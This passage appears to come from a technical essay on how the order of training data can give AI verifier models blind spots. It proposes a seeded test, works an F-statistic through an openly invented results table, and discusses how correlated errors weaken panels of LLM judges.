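A verifier may learn to catch an error and then lose the skill, as happened with retraining on fresh outputs and with safety training. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the network that had correctly named 30.5% of conflicting objects named only 4.7% after a single pass through images in which texture was a reliable cue. After 48 passes, every network scored zero. New data that rewarded the cue caused this loss, so a developer cannot assume that reordering the same examples would also cause it.

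Some trace of the training order can remain even after a final stage of mixed training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a language model on six similar datasets, one after another, each about different people. A linear probe could then predict with about 90% accuracy whether the model had learned about a person in the first stage or the last. After 30 further passes through all six datasets mixed together, the probe's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers mixed the datasets from the start, the probe did no better than chance.

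When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on an older dataset, that dataset's position in the model's activations moved to the "most recent" end, so the position mainly reflects how recently the model saw the data. They did not measure whether the model made more errors about people it had learned about earlier, so their result shows that models encode training order but does not show that this encoding causes blind spots.

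### Order effects in human learning

Experiments with people have cleanly compared the effects of showing the same examples in different orders. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) ran four experiments with 570 participants, who watched a "magic egg" change the length of a stick. In one version, the egg multiplied the stick's length by the number of stripes on the egg, then subtracted the number of spots.

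One group first saw three examples that revealed the effect of the stripes, then three that involved both stripes and spots. Another group saw the same two sets in the reverse order. At the end, 37.8% of the first group described the correct rule, compared with 6% of the second. The earlier examples stayed on the screen, so forgetting them can't explain the difference. Among people who began with the harder examples, 89% proposed a complicated rule at the halfway point. Half of these people kept their rule or made it more complicated after seeing the easier examples.

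Order also affected which of two equally complicated rules people chose when both fitted all the evidence. With one sequence, 25.4% described the rule that multiplies before subtracting, compared with 8.7% when the two halves were swapped.

These results show that order can change what a learner concludes from the same evidence. They are weak evidence about verifiers, because the participants saw only six examples and wrote down a rule halfway through. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to people saving an early idea and building on it, a process closer to Peano's tactics than to small changes in a network's weights.

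### A test that isolates order

Comparing one verifier per order is not enough. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) describes two setups for fine-tuning a model on cybersecurity data that used the same examples in different shuffles. Their scores on one test differed by 13 points, but two runs of a single setup could differ by 10.8. The following test would separate the two kinds of variation:

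1. Collect correct and faulty solutions, and label each error by class.
2. Set aside 400 faulty solutions from each class, along with some correct ones.
3. Arrange the remaining solutions in three fixed sequences: easy to hard, hard to easy, and shuffled.
4. Train four verifiers on each sequence, using the same pretrained model, the same four random seeds and the same number of updates. The seed controls everything random except the order, such as the starting weights of any new layers.
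5. For each verifier, count the share of held-out errors it misses in each class.

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) recommends pairing seeds in this way. It also suggests publishing a digital fingerprint of each sequence so that others can confirm which order the researchers used.

The table gives invented results. Each cell lists the percentage of errors missed by the four verifiers, with their mean in brackets.

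| Class of error | Easy to hard | Hard to easy | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slips | 7, 10, 6, 9 (8) | 8, 11, 9, 8 (9) | 10, 7, 9, 8 (8.5) |
| Misused lemmas | 14, 27, 18, 21 (20) | 31, 19, 26, 20 (24) | 13, 22, 25, 16 (19) |
| Missing assumptions | 38, 44, 41, 45 (42) | 22, 27, 24, 23 (24) | 26, 33, 30, 31 (30) |

A standard statistic compares the variation between orders with the variation between seeds:

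$$F=\frac{n\,s^2_{\text{orders}}}{s^2_{\text{seeds}}}.$$

Here *n* is the number of seeds per order, *s*²_orders is the variance of the three means, and *s*²_seeds is the average variance within an order. For missing assumptions, the means are 42, 24 and 30, which average 32. The variance between orders is (10² + 8² + 2²)/2 = 84. The variances within orders are 10, 4.7 and 8.7, which average 7.8. So *F* is 4 × 84 / 7.8, or about 43.

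If order made no difference, *F* would usually be near 1 and would exceed 4.3 only 5% of the time. Testing three classes makes it more likely that at least one exceeds that threshold by chance, so a stricter threshold of 6.7 is more appropriate. *F* is well above 6.7 for missing assumptions, but only 0.4 for calculation slips and 0.9 for misused lemmas.

The results for misused lemmas show why the repeats matter. From the first seed alone, easy-to-hard training seems far better (14% missed, compared with 31%). From the second alone, it seems worse (27%, compared with 19%).

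A high *F* should count as an order effect only if three other conditions hold:

- The difference is large enough to matter, by a standard set in advance, such as five percentage points.
- The verifiers accept about the same share of correct solutions. Otherwise, one order may simply have produced stricter verifiers.
- The difference appears again on a second set of held-out errors. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) warns that a network can do unusually well on one test set without being more accurate on new data.

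Even then, the result would apply only to these three sequences. A claim about easy-to-hard training in general would need several easy-to-hard sequences that put equally difficult examples in different orders. Researchers should also repeat the test with updates of constant size. Updates usually shrink during training, so late examples change the weights less, and this could be the real reason their position matters.

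Order could still matter even if *F* is low. Yang and Park combined ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders and found that neither predicted the result by itself. An order that worked well with one set of starting weights could do badly with another. In the proposed test, this would appear as variation between seeds, and no order would be reliably better.

The test also can't detect blind spots that arise because training order changes which data the verifier sees, through a filter or a path that misses some errors. To find those, researchers could let each sequence produce its own training data, then shuffle that data and train a new verifier on it. If the new verifier has the same blind spot, the data selection is enough to cause it.

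### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Suppose half the solutions in an ordinary test are correct, and every verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones. Among the faulty solutions, 80% contain calculation slips, 15% misuse a lemma and 5% lack an assumption. With the invented results above, overall accuracy is 91.8% for easy-to-hard training, 91.5% for hard-to-easy and 91.9% for shuffled. A developer choosing between the first two by accuracy would pick easy-to-hard training, which fails to catch 42% of missing assumptions, compared with 24% for hard-to-easy.

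Real models can differ even more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the main test. But on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. This range shows how much results can vary between training runs, but not how much of that variation comes from order.

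### Combining verifiers trained in different orders

If different orders produce different blind spots, a developer could use several verifiers together. This helps less when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

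$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The correct answers came from votes by 100 people, and some questions were ambiguous, so not every shared "error" was necessarily a mistake.

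Retraining the same model may add little variety. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two judges that differed only in their random seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel provided only 0.11 of an independent judge. Verifiers trained on data in deliberately different orders might vary more, but Hossain and colleagues did not test this.

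Suppose the developer in the invented example rejects a solution if either an easy-to-hard or a hard-to-easy verifier rejects it. If the verifiers' misses are independent, the pair overlooks about 10% of missing assumptions (0.42 × 0.24). If the easy-to-hard verifier overlooks everything the hard-to-easy one does, the pair overlooks 24%, the same as the hard-to-easy verifier alone. In either case, the pair rejects between 5% and 10% of correct solutions, compared with 5% for one verifier. Mixing the orders is worthwhile only if the mixed pair catches more errors than two hard-to-easy verifiers trained with different seeds, without rejecting more correct solutions.

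A majority vote would be a poor safety check, because two verifiers with the same blind spot would outvote a third that caught the error. Average correlation can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues simulated errors that fooled one group of judges together, the correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel looked more independent, but its majority decisions had become less reliable. Developers should therefore count shared misses separately for each class of error. If verifiers trained in every order miss the same class, new training data or a different base model is more likely to help than another order.
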